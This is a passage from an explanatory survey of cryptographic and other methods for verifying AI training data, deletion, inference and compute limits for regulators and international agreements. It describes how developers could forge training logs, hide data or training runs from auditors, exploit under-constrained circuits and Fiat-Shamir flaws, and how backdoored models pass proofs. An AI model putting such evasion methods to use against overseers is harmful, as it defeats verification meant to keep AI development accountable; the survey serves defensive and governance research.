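A hospital that licenses its records to a developer might want proof that the model was trained on them. A novelist who suspects that the developer copied her book might want proof that it was never used. A patient who knows that the developer used his file, and asks for it to be deleted, might want proof that it no longer influences the model.

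The hospital's request is the easiest to meet. The developer can use one Merkle opening to show that a record belongs to the committed dataset, and then has to prove only the training steps that used it. The novelist's request requires the developer to account for every record and every step, because a single undisclosed step could have used the book.

### Showing that a record is absent

In an ordinary Merkle tree, a record could be in any leaf that the developer hasn't opened. Sorting solves this. The developer hashes every record, arranges the hashes in increasing order and builds the tree over the sorted list. Here is a small example, with two-digit numbers in place of real hashes:

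```
position:    1    2    3    4
hash:       08   23   47   91
```

Suppose the novelist's book has the hash 60. The developer opens positions 3 and 4, which hold 47 and 91. The left and right turns along each path reveal the positions, so the novelist can see that the two leaves are adjacent. In a sorted list, 60 would have to come between them, so the book isn't in the tree. Two dummy leaves, with the smallest and largest possible values, cover hashes that would come before the first real leaf or after the last.

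If the list weren't sorted, the developer could hide 60 in position 1, so the developer also has to prove, once per dataset, that each hash is smaller than the next. After that, a query on a dataset of a billion records takes two openings, or 1,920 bytes of hashes.

The novelist must be able to compute her book's hash, so the developer can't mix a secret random string into each record's hash. Without that string, anyone who sees the neighbouring hashes could test guesses about the records they came from. The developer can prevent this by proving in zero knowledge that two suitable neighbours exist, without revealing them.

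### What exact matching misses

Removing one comma from the book changes its hash completely. The proof therefore doesn't cover a lightly edited copy, a translation, a paraphrase or a long quotation in a review. Proofs of deletion have the same problem, because a patient's details may also appear in someone else's record. ZkAudit's copyright audit, described earlier, checks for close resemblance rather than exact copies, but it has to compare the work with every training example.

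The developer could also have trained on data outside the committed set. Only a proof of the whole training run rules this out, and it covers only that run. If the run started from an existing model, that model may have been trained on the book. The committed data may also include text generated by another model trained on it.

### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for a practical check that doesn't require proving every step. The developer gives an auditor a transcript containing the data, code, settings and regular checkpoints. The auditor sees all of it and must keep it confidential.

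The transcript resembles a proof-of-learning log but must meet a stricter standard. A developer hiding illegal data might be willing to spend more computation on a forgery than on training, so the check has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery.

Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the training data to limit the developer's choices. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character of one example changes both. The developer therefore doesn't know in advance what the weights will be when training reaches a given example, which makes it hard to doctor that example to produce a particular gradient. Choi and colleagues argue, without proof, that it is also hard to find a seed that leads to a chosen final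 model.

The auditor then tests what the model has memorised. Language models predict a text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization = average error on held-out texts − error on this text.

In a genuine transcript, the model's memorization of a batch of texts typically increases most at the first checkpoint after it trained on that batch. Made-up checkpoints lack this pattern.

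The auditor can use the same measurements to limit how much of the claimed data the developer could have skipped. Suppose a tenth of the held-out texts have a jump below some threshold, but only 2% of the claimed training texts do. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of them should also fall below the threshold. If so, the developer skipped at most 20% of the claimed texts, since a tenth of 20% is 2%.

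The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| False claim | Simulated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Switch to another run after checkpoint 9 | Caught: a large jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier texts |
| Invented checkpoints | Straight line to the final weights from checkpoint 5 | Caught: no memorization pattern |
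| Claiming data the model never saw | Skip 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Flagged by the bound on skipped data |
| Hiding extra data | Add 5% code or 50% web text to one segment | Missed by the memorization test, caught by retraining the segment |

Testing memorization on 1% of the texts adds about 1.3% to the training computation. The auditor also retrains the segments in which the weights moved unusually far, along with a few random ones. This retraining is additional computation, and each of the 18 segments is about 5.6% of the run.

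The checks are therefore better at showing that the developer used the data it claims than that it used nothing else. The auditor can't test for memorization of texts it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The 5% addition in the table is about 25 million tokens, or roughly 190 novels, and a single novel would be far harder to find.

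A developer could also make small direct edits to the weights, or hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports. Reinforcement learning is outside the scheme because its data doesn't exist when the developer computes the seed. The memorization pattern did become clearer as models grew, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion weights, but it was weaker near the end of training.

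### Tying an answer to an authorized dataset

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, address the hospital's request without proving the training. The hospital signs a description of its dataset that includes a Merkle root, and the provider fine-tunes a model on the data. With each reply, the provider proves four things in zero knowledge:

- The hospital signed the committed description.
- A committed set of numbers is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base model's weights.
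- The provider correctly computed a fingerprint of that difference, by multiplying its entries by pseudorandom factors and adding them up.
- A published hash links the description to this prompt and this reply.

None of this shows that training on the dataset produced the difference in weights, or that the fine-tuned model wrote the reply. A provider could obtain the signed description, fine-tune on scraped forum posts, have a third model answer the question, and still make a valid proof. The soundness theorem doesn't exclude this, because its definition of a forged proof covers only cases where the hospital never signed the description.

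Namazi and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract to provide assurance that the reply comes from a model trained on the authorized data. They suggest adding separate proofs of training and inference, which would fill the gap but bring back most of the computation they hoped to avoid. Even then, the reply could draw on what the base model had learned from other data.

The reported speed is also unclear. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights, the main benchmarks give proving times of 0.84 to 1.45 seconds, while a comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

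### Why the weights can't show deletion

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand the deletion of their data. The safest way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain the model without the record. A developer who wants to avoid retraining might try to show that the existing model could have come from the remaining data.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* how a developer can forge a training log to hide its use of a patient's file. Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. In a model with a single weight, for example, a batch with gradients of 2 and 4 has the same effect as one with gradients of 1 and 5, because both average 3. The developer finds every batch in the log that contained the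 file and replaces each with a batch that lacks the file but would have changed the weights in almost the same way. The checkpoints stay the same, and the log now appears to come from training without the file.

Large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If b is the batch size and σ² is the total variance of the updates from single examples, then

P(a batch's update is at least ε from the mean) ≤ σ² / (bε²).

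With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, the probability is at most 1%. Two batches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging succeeds at any positive tolerance if the batches are large enough. But with σ² = 1 and ε = 10^-6, the bound is uninformative unless b exceeds a trillion.

A forger can do much better by searching. In experiments on a small digit classifier, Thudi and colleagues drew many random batches that excluded the unwanted example and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 examples per batch, the error was about 10^-6. It stayed below 10^-4 even when they drew the replacements from a sixtieth of the data. They left language models to future work.

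An auditor who accepts such errors can't tell from the weights, or even from all the checkpoints, whether the developer deleted the file, because the same checkpoints are consistent with training with or without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of deletion has to be about the procedure, since the developer can show that it ran a particular deletion algorithm but not that the weights have a property only deletion could give them.

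### How hard forging is

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) disputes how much these forgeries prove. It gives conditions that an auditor can check efficiently at a given checkpoint. If they hold, no other set of examples can produce exactly the same update at that checkpoint. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable.

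The two results are compatible, because one concerns exact equality and the other allows a small error. Baluta and colleagues found that in practice, small errors grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models. So a forged log shows only that each step looks plausible by itself, not that honest training on the substituted batches would have produced the developer's model.

The errors in a forgery may also expose it. *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think* found that they were orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest runs on several types of hardware. An auditor could therefore set a much tighter tolerance, or allow no error at all by repeating the training bit for bit.

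Better forgeries remain possible. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) constructs different batches that produce the same gradient in one-layer networks, if the forger may use any numbers as inputs. It is still unknown whether this can work with valid images. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that for linear regression and one-layer networks, very few possible data points could serve as forgeries.

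Baluta has presented the unforgeability test as a way to settle copyright lawsuits over training data. But the test can only show which examples fit a recorded training step. A court would still need evidence that the record is complete and that the developer made it during the actual training run.

### Proving the deletion procedure

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for verifying deletion. The developer keeps one list of hashed training records and another of hashed deleted records, and commits to both lists and to the model. It then proves that it ran the agreed training function each time it adds data, and the agreed deletion function each time it deletes data.

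Every proof also shows that the two lists have no record in common and that the developer hasn't removed anything from the deletion list. The patient only has to check that his record is on the deletion list, because it then can't be in the training data. This replaces the sorted tree's proof of absence with a proof of membership, which takes less than a second. He or an auditor he trusts has to keep checking later proofs to be sure the developer hasn't put the record back.

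The agreed functions are deterministic, with any random seed fixed in advance, so the developer can't search for convenient replacement batches. Thudi and colleagues had warned that proving the computation wouldn't be enough if the developer could still choose which examples to use.

The proof's value is limited by how well the agreed deletion function works. The one-weight model from the previous section started at 2, trained on two examples and ended at 2.1088. To delete the first example, the developer could use any of three methods that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested. The last column of the table gives each method's proving time for deleting 10 of 100 records from a linear model with ten input features.

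| Method | Procedure | New weight | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Start again without the example | 1.9900 | 4 min 58 s |
| Amnesiac unlearning | Subtract the update the example caused | 1.9888 | 2 min 18 s |
| Optimization-based unlearning | Take a step that increases the error on the example | 1.9986 | 53 s |

Only retraining gives the weight the model would have had without the example. Amnesiac unlearning comes close but doesn't remove the first example's effect on the second update. A developer could give a valid proof for any of the three procedures, so the patient or a regulator has to decide beforehand which one counts as deletion.

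The protocol doesn't stop a developer from adding the same data again under a new user's name. It also doesn't prove that the developer has stopped serving the old model. That would require a proof of inference tied to the new commitment. The models tested were also tiny, and proving the initial training of a neural network with four hidden neurons on 100 records took 24 minutes.

For language models, deletion by retraining is most realistic when the record was used only in fine-tuning. VFT, the fine-tuning system described earlier, would take about a day to prove a rerun of a few thousand steps. A developer could process deletion requests in monthly batches. It could also divide the data into ten parts and train a separate model on each. Deleting a record would then require retraining only one model, but the developer would have to run all ten and combine their answers. If the record was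 in the pre-training data, the developer would have to repeat and prove the pre-training run.

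## What a valid proof does and does not establish

Suppose a bank asks a hosted model whether a loan contract allows early repayment. The model answers "Yes, without a fee", and the accompanying proof passes the bank's check. If the proof covers the whole reply, the bank can conclude that someone who held the committed weights computed this text from this prompt, under the published rule for choosing tokens. The bank also knows that the weights are the same as in every other valid proof with that commitment.

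A valid proof does not establish where or when the computation took place. *FlashProve-Next* claims that the prover has a record of a valid computation, whichever GPU produced it. A provider could compute that record on a rented machine a day after sending its reply. Song argues that this saves the provider no work, since it takes at least as much as honest inference, but that is true only if the provider has to prove every reply.

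### Truth, safety and backdoors

The contract may in fact charge a fee. If the model misread it, the proof is still valid, because the wrong answer was computed correctly from the model's weights. The bank could use an accuracy score tied to the same commitment to estimate how often the model misreads such contracts, but someone would have to read this contract to find out whether the model misread it.

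The model may also have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoor is part of the committed weights, so the triggered replies also come with valid proofs. Random testing is unlikely to find it, since a trigger of 12 lower-case letters is one of about 10^17 possibilities. Evidence about the training data and inspection of the weights can reduce the risk, but neither can currently rule out a backdoor in a large model.

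Proofs expose an insider who adds a backdoor after the commitment, because the changed weights no longer match the committed ones. *AViD Workshop 2026* cites this protection as a reason for developers to adopt verifiable inference.

### The proved model and the served model

Test results for Meta's original Llama 4 Maverick may not hold for the integer version that FlashProve proves. Because the original weights are public, an auditor can repeat the conversion to confirm that the two versions are related, but she would still have to rerun the tests on the integer version.

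If a provider serves a floating-point version of a model but proves the integer version, the proof shows only that the integer model supports the reply. Sable avoids this gap by requiring the provider to serve the integer model, and *FlashProve-Next* avoids it by checking the floating-point run within a tolerance.

According to noze, Attestable's system proves the non-linear steps in floating point but converts the matrix products to 8-bit integers. Some providers already serve models with 8-bit integer products, so the gap between the computation proved and the one the provider runs could become small. It would disappear only if the serving software also rounded every non-linear step exactly as the proof requires.

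### Hidden prompts, tools and filters

If the bank can see the whole input that the proof covers, it will see any system prompt. If the provider only commits to a secret prompt, as *FlashProve-Next* allows, the bank knows that the provider used the committed prompt, but that prompt could still instruct the model to favour the provider's own loans. An auditor would have to read the prompt and check that it matches the commitment.

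A model with access to tools might look up the lender's fees on a website. The proof treats the page's text as input, so if the page is out of date, the model can give a false answer with a valid proof. A copy of the page signed by the lender would show where the text came from, but not whether it was correct.

Many providers also run a filter, a separate program that checks replies before customers see them. If the filter edits a reply, the text no longer matches the proof, and the bank's check fails. If the filter instead rejects the reply and the model tries again, the second reply can have its own valid proof. *FlashProve-Next* leaves filters to separate commitments. It also doesn't stop a provider from trying many values of the provider's own random number and sending the reply it likes best, which Sable does prevent.

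### Other activity on the machine

A proof about one computation provides no information about any other. While one GPU answers a customer's question, another could be training an undeclared model. Even a proof of every reply wouldn't show that the rest of the hardware was idle. That would take independent evidence of what each machine was doing, such as records of its network traffic.

The provider may also have kept a copy of the contract. Zero knowledge protects the provider's secrets from the bank, but the provider usually sees the bank's prompt in full. Hardware attestation of the serving software is more useful than a proof of inference for showing that the provider didn't store the prompt.

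### Missing constraints

All these conclusions assume that the verifier rejects false claims, but a bug can cause it to accept them. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), collected 141 vulnerabilities in zkSNARK software from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers. Of these, 124 could let a prover get a false claim accepted, 14 interfered with valid proofs, and 3 leaked secrets.

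Of the 141 cases, 99 came from the circuits, the equations that describe the computation. In 95 of those 99, the circuit was under-constrained, so it accepted values it should have rejected.

| Cause of the circuit bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong translation of a program's logic into equations | 34 |
| Missing limits on inputs | 25 |
| Value computed but not tied to any equation | 14 |
| Unsafe reuse of an existing circuit | 9 |
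| Overflow and other finite-field errors | 8 |
| Other | 9 |

Chaliasos and colleagues describe a small circuit that multiplies the square root of a secret number X by a public number C. The prover supplies the root s, and the circuit checks that s × s = X. For X = 9 and C = 2, the expected result is 6, but a prover can also get −6 accepted because −3 squares to 9 too. A developer who needs the positive root has to add a range check on s.

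A similar mistake in a language-model proof could let a provider pass off the second-best token as the best. To show that a token has the highest score, the prover subtracts every other score from it and uses a range check to prove that no difference is negative. If the developer forgets the range check, any token will pass.

These counts don't give a bug rate for neural-network provers, because the sample was mainly blockchain systems and many of the bugs had no demonstrated exploit. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack, but attacks can be hard to detect because zero-knowledge proofs hide the private values.

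Even with correct circuits, a verifier that omits a check can accept an invalid proof. Code4rena (2025), a platform for security audits, describes such a bug in SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine that uses recursion. Each final proof identifies the list of inner checking programs the prover used. Two of SP1's verification functions never compared that list with the trusted one, so a prover could substitute its own.

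### The 2025 attack on Fiat-Shamir

The Fiat-Shamir transform can also fail, even when the circuit has all its constraints. The simplest mistake is to leave part of the claim out of the hash. The prover can then learn the challenge and adjust that part to fit it. Chaliasos and colleagues trace one family of these bugs, called Frozen Heart, to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems.

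In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov got false claims accepted even though the hash covered everything it should. They attacked a standard protocol based on GKR, in which the prover commits to the witness, claims certain outputs, and gets the first challenge from a hash. The verifier then compares the claimed outputs with the circuit's real ones at the point given by that challenge.

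The attackers design a circuit that computes the same hash internally, so its outputs can depend on the challenge the verifier will use. Suppose the circuit has two outputs, arithmetic is modulo 101, and the challenge is 5. The circuit outputs 5 and 4, whose extension is 5 − x. The prover claims that both outputs are 0, whose extension is 0 everywhere. The two extensions agree at x = 5, the only point the verifier tests. The prover can then follow the rest of the protocol honestly, because every later claim is true. A live verifier who picked the point at random would miss the false claim with probability 1/101, and far less often with the much larger fields used in practice.

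A more general version of the attack starts from any circuit and any desired output. The attacker constructs a second circuit that computes the same function, along with a proof that the verifier accepts as showing that this circuit gives the desired output. Testing the second circuit wouldn't reveal the problem, because its outputs always match the original's.

*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* lists three conditions that make the attack possible. First, people use these proof systems for general programs, so an attacker can choose a malicious one. Second, the GKR prover doesn't commit to the intermediate values. Third, the witness is large enough to contain a commitment or a hash. Sable's prover does commit to the intermediate values, so the published attack probably doesn't apply to it directly.

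Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) treats the result as a warning that security proofs that idealise the hash function can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in reality. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situation "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks to follow.

The risk of a malicious circuit probably depends on who writes it. The threat is realistic if a service accepts programs from strangers. It is much less likely if a public compiler builds the circuit from a standard network architecture, though it is unclear whether secret weights alone could make an ordinary network imitate the hash. A verifier can reduce the risk by inspecting the circuit's source code and using a hash too complex for the circuit to compute.

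### Formal verification

The main response to these failures is formal verification, in which software such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Pogorelec reports that the slow verifier agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof.

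That agreement is reassuring but limited, because a missing check in the C++ program would matter only for a forged proof that exploits it, and a test set contains only the forgeries that somebody thought of. A customer with a lot at stake could run the slow verifier as well. If the soundness theorem treats the hash function as perfectly random, as such theorems usually do, it doesn't cover attacks like the one on GKR.

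Anthropic also acknowledges that the system's paper, Lean protocol and running code aren't guaranteed to match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the intended claims, and the team provides an interactive visualizer to help with this. No part of the prover is formally verified. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, for example by reusing the random values meant to mask them.

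*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives several examples of AI systems mistranslating mathematical text into Lean. If the Lean statement of a theorem is faithful to the written one, Lean's acceptance establishes the theorem, even if the written proof contains an error. If the Lean statement is wrong, Lean may have checked a correct proof of something else. The person reviewing FlashProve should therefore concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a tool that makes this easier by showing the English and Lean versions side by side. In the same project, Lean exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics, where the company had claimed a stronger form of zero knowledge than its protocol provided.

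Hidden assumptions can also limit a theorem. In October 2025, Succinct announced Lean proofs of correctness for 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube, a newer version of its virtual machine. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes an error in one of these instructions, a jump called JALR. The processor specification requires the machine to clear the last bit of the target address, so a jump to 1,001 should go to 1,000. SP1 skipped this step and then required the address to be a multiple of 4, so it couldn't prove a correct run that jumped to 1,001.

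The Lean theorem for JALR assumed that the address was already a multiple of 4. A standard suite of processor tests found the bug. Gunton expects little practical harm, because compilers almost never produce such jumps. Each theorem also covers only one instruction. The Lean proofs assumed that the parts of SP1 that connect the instructions, keep memory consistent and supply certain lookup tables work correctly.

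Verifying the code would narrow the gap. Axiom's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* reports Lean proofs that two sets of hash circuits include every necessary constraint. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Similar work on FlashProve's C++ verifier seems feasible, but it would have to prove that the program implements the protocol, not just that it never crashes with a memory error.

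### What leaks around a proof

Zero knowledge limits what an observer can learn from the contents of a proof, but the proof's size, arrival time or absence can still reveal information. For example, if a proof grows with the number of tokens the model processed, its size reveals the length of a hidden prompt. Proving time may depend on which experts a mixture-of-experts model used. When a provider proves requests in batches, a delay could also reveal information about other customers' requests.

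*FlashProve-Next* requires that proof size, timing, queueing and failures not depend on secrets. A provider could partly meet this requirement by padding every proof to a fixed size and releasing proofs on a fixed schedule, but this would use more bandwidth and delay the proofs. The design is also meant to hide the number of layers, their width and whether the model is a mixture of experts, but the current version only partly does so because its public settings fix the network's rough dimensions. Some information is public by design. Customers can see when the provider changes its commitment, and many APIs already report how many hidden reasoning tokens they used.

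Refusals are harder to disguise. Suppose an outsider wants to know which of two models is behind a commitment. On a carefully chosen prompt, rounding differences prevent a proof on average once in 1,000 attempts with the first model and never with the second, so a single failure identifies the first model. If the first model is behind the commitment, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

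*FlashProve-Next* sets a limit of 2^-20, about one in a million, on the failure rate of an honest service, even for prompts designed to cause failures. If those failures still depended on the hidden numbers, an attacker would need about a million requests for the same 63% chance of at least one failure, and a large customer could send that many. The design tries to remove the dependence by checking the floating-point run directly, and it requires a public log of outages. An honest provider could then explain a missing proof without revealing anything about the model, if customers can check that the outages were real.

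## Uses in regulation and international agreements

A government might want to check that a company serves only approved models, that a training run stayed under a compute limit, or that a data centre runs existing models without training new ones. Each of these checks needs a different proof, and inspectors or sensors have to verify what each proof does not cover.

### Which proof fits which rule

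Proofs of inference are well suited to enforcing a rule that companies use only approved models. The regulator lists the cryptographic commitments of the approved models, then demands proof that one of those models produced each reply in a random sample from the company's log. Sampling can't detect replies missing from the log, such as those from undeclared servers. Approval can also rest on a proof of the committed model's score on an auditor's inputs, and Xia and colleagues point out that the work needed for this proof doesn't depend on how long the model was trained.

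The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model of that size reaches the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

A developer could appear to stay below the compute threshold by training on 12 trillion tokens and declaring only the last 4 trillion. A proof of training would prevent this if it covered all training from publicly fixed starting weights to the weights the developer serves. It wouldn't include the compute used for abandoned trial runs or by a larger model that wrote the training data, so the rule has to specify whether these count toward the threshold.

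*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests using proofs of training for assurance under the EU AI Act, but nobody can yet prove a training run of this size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see checking compliance with the compute threshold as the most immediate use of their sampling design. The developer would prove during training that the run was still within the limit.

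A ban on training in a data centre is harder to check, because a proof of one reply gives no information about the chips' other work. The operator has to account for everything that leaves the machines. Devices on the network cables would record what each rack of servers sends, and the operator would prove that a permitted model produced each message in a random sample. The operator could not prove this for gradients exchanged between racks during training.

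The verifier might not need a list of permitted models. A reply depends on fixed weights and a prompt, and a prompt of a million tokens takes only about 2 MB. A training step for a trillion-weight model also depends on the latest weights and the optimizer's running averages, which take about 10 TB in total. If the operator had to prove that every sampled output followed from old, committed weights and a few megabytes of new input, it could do little training.

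In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) compares this approach with checking that training stays within a limit, which is technically harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against relying on inference-only checks for everything, but doesn't oppose using them. One problem is that permitted inference can support forbidden training. A monitored data centre could write and grade millions of practice solutions, which a much smaller hidden cluster could then use for reinforcement learning.

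All three rules leave a gap for hidden hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking declared computation from searching for undeclared computation, which could take place in a known data centre or a secret one. Proofs mainly help with declared computation. Baker and colleagues argue that a system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the easiest route. For example, if proofs catch 99% of false declarations but inspectors find only 30% of secret data centres, a state that wants to cheat will build one.

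### Changing views of cryptographic proofs

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying training with checkpoint records. Chips would occasionally save a trace of the weights they held, and inspectors would compare the traces with a training log and could re-run part of the logged training. He thought cryptographic proofs were too slow for "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models" (quoted in Peigné-Lefebvre et al.).

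Baker and colleagues also favour re-running random parts of the log, with extra tests to catch forgeries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical. They estimated a 500,000-fold overhead for training and worried that the proofs would expose the model's architecture, which developers may want to keep secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replied in June 2026 that both problems come from the older methods, which prove the whole computation. Their design proves only random parts of the run and keeps the architecture in a private specification, which the developer commits to before training. This would probably protect the architecture, but the regulator would learn only that the training followed a specification it can't read. To learn anything about the specification itself, such as how many operations each step takes, the regulator would need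 another proof. The low overhead is also still an estimate.

Some researchers argue that verification tools must exist before negotiations begin, because states may otherwise have no enforceable agreement to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no system for verifying compliance. The same researchers expect a working prototype of their verification design to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specialised verification chips.

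Harack, Trager and colleagues were more optimistic about hardware in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They thought states might design, build and install verification devices outside the AI chips after as little as several months of focused work. The estimates differ partly because these devices could be simple and use older manufacturing methods. The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also needs such a device.

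Political interest grew in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. When Anthropic released FlashProve in November, it listed checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" as one possible use of provable inference. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports the release as "intermediate progress".

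### Would one token in a billion be enough?

Also in the summer of 2026, people working on plans for a slowdown debated whether slow proofs might already be good enough. In one experiment with very small models, proving a token took more than a million times as long as computing it. At that speed, a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs could prove about one token in a billion.

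If a verifier checks each token with a probability of one in a billion, an operator that sends a billion false tokens has about a 63% chance of being caught. A token can carry a little over two bytes of hidden information, so a billion tokens could carry about 2 GB. A full gradient for a trillion-weight model takes 1,000 GB at one byte per weight, so the operator would probably be caught long before it could send one uncompressed gradient.

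According to a reply based on conversations with specialists in zero-knowledge proofs, the calculation leaves out the context. A server does new work only for the latest token, but a proof has to cover all the earlier ones as well. With 10,000 tokens of context, the proving work grows 10,000-fold, and the data centre could prove only one token in 10 trillion. The operator could then expect to send about 20 TB of hidden data before being caught, enough for around 20 full gradients, or many more if it compressed them.

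The objection is right, but FlashProve makes it much less serious. Its overhead is about 72-fold for each token in the text, so proving one new token after a full 1,024-token window, including the context, takes about 74,000 times as much work as processing one token. With 0.1% of its compute, a data centre could prove one token in 74 million, so the operator could hide only around 160 MB of data before it should expect to be caught.

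For 10,000 tokens of context, the same overhead would allow one proof per 720 million tokens, slightly better than the original one in a billion. FlashProve can't handle contexts that long, and attention would increase the computation per token, so proofs would actually be less frequent. Proving whole replies, as Sable does, checks many more tokens with a similar amount of computation. This helps if the false tokens are scattered across many replies, but much less if the operator concentrates them in a few entirely false ones.

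Cost alone therefore no longer seems to rule out sampling. Sampling still requires a proof system with no missing constraints, and the proved computation has to match the recorded traffic.

### Proofs and other kinds of evidence

On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on AI verification for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Their report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, discusses proofs alongside hardware attestation, re-execution and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use.

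| Method | What the parties must trust | What might leak | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the checking software | A little, through timing and proof size | Tens of times the original computation for each reply proved | Prototypes for inference, designs for frontier training |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's designer, its maker and whoever manages the keys | Potentially everything, if someone breaks the chip's security | Little extra computation, but insecure chips may need replacing | Available, with limits for the largest models |
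| Trusted re-execution | The chips that repeat the work and the barriers around them | Prompts, training methods and perhaps weights | About one extra run for each sampled item, and more on different chips | Prototypes |
| Physical sensors | The sensors and their installation | Rough patterns of activity | From one sensor per rack to one per chip | Early research |

Attestation is easiest to use when a customer already trusts the chip maker. It is much less suitable between rival states, because one side may control the data centre and distrust the other side's chip industry. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be enough alone. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If states decided that existing chips were too insecure, replacing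 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" for re-execution, which both sides help to secure. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, and the party under inspection controls what information leaves the building. Limiting the rate at which data can leave protects model weights better than it protects ideas. If only 1,000 bits per second could escape, copying a 1 TB model would take about 250 years, but copying a 10 kB description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk because the secrets stay with their owner.

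Sensors reveal much less, which can make them easier for a rival state to accept. A power meter might show that a cluster used far more electricity than its declared work required, without revealing any weights or prompts. But a small training run could fall within the estimate's margin of error and go undetected. Baker and colleagues think that narrow margins might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices. Unlike a proof, sensors can also cover work that the operator never declared.

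Harack and colleagues use cryptography more sparingly. Data centres would commit to their data and code, using either attestation or devices on the network. The operator would later take the original files to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Software there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

Running the tests in a neutral data centre can also keep them secret from the developer. In a protocol like zkLLMPoT, the auditor has to send the test texts to the developer. A government that wants to test whether a model can help design a biological weapon may not want to hand over its questions. In a neutral data centre, neither side has to see the other's secrets, but both have to trust the building, the chips and the software.

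### What exists today

The EU's 10^25 threshold is in force, but enforcement relies on what developers report. A US executive order with a 10^26 threshold, revoked in 2025, also relied on self-reporting. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that no technical method exists to check developers' claims about their training.

Some tools are already in limited use. Leading AI chips include attestation features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Participants at the May workshop considered it technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which model version is running. FlashProve and Attestable's alpha product now provide such proofs for particular models, but they are working prototypes, far from a system that two rival governments would trust.

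International monitoring of AI data centres remains a proposal. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify some other agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers faster measures, including unplugging the cables between racks, limiting bandwidth, periodically erasing memory and recomputing sampled outputs. It found no prototype that met the thresholds needed to slow training substantially.

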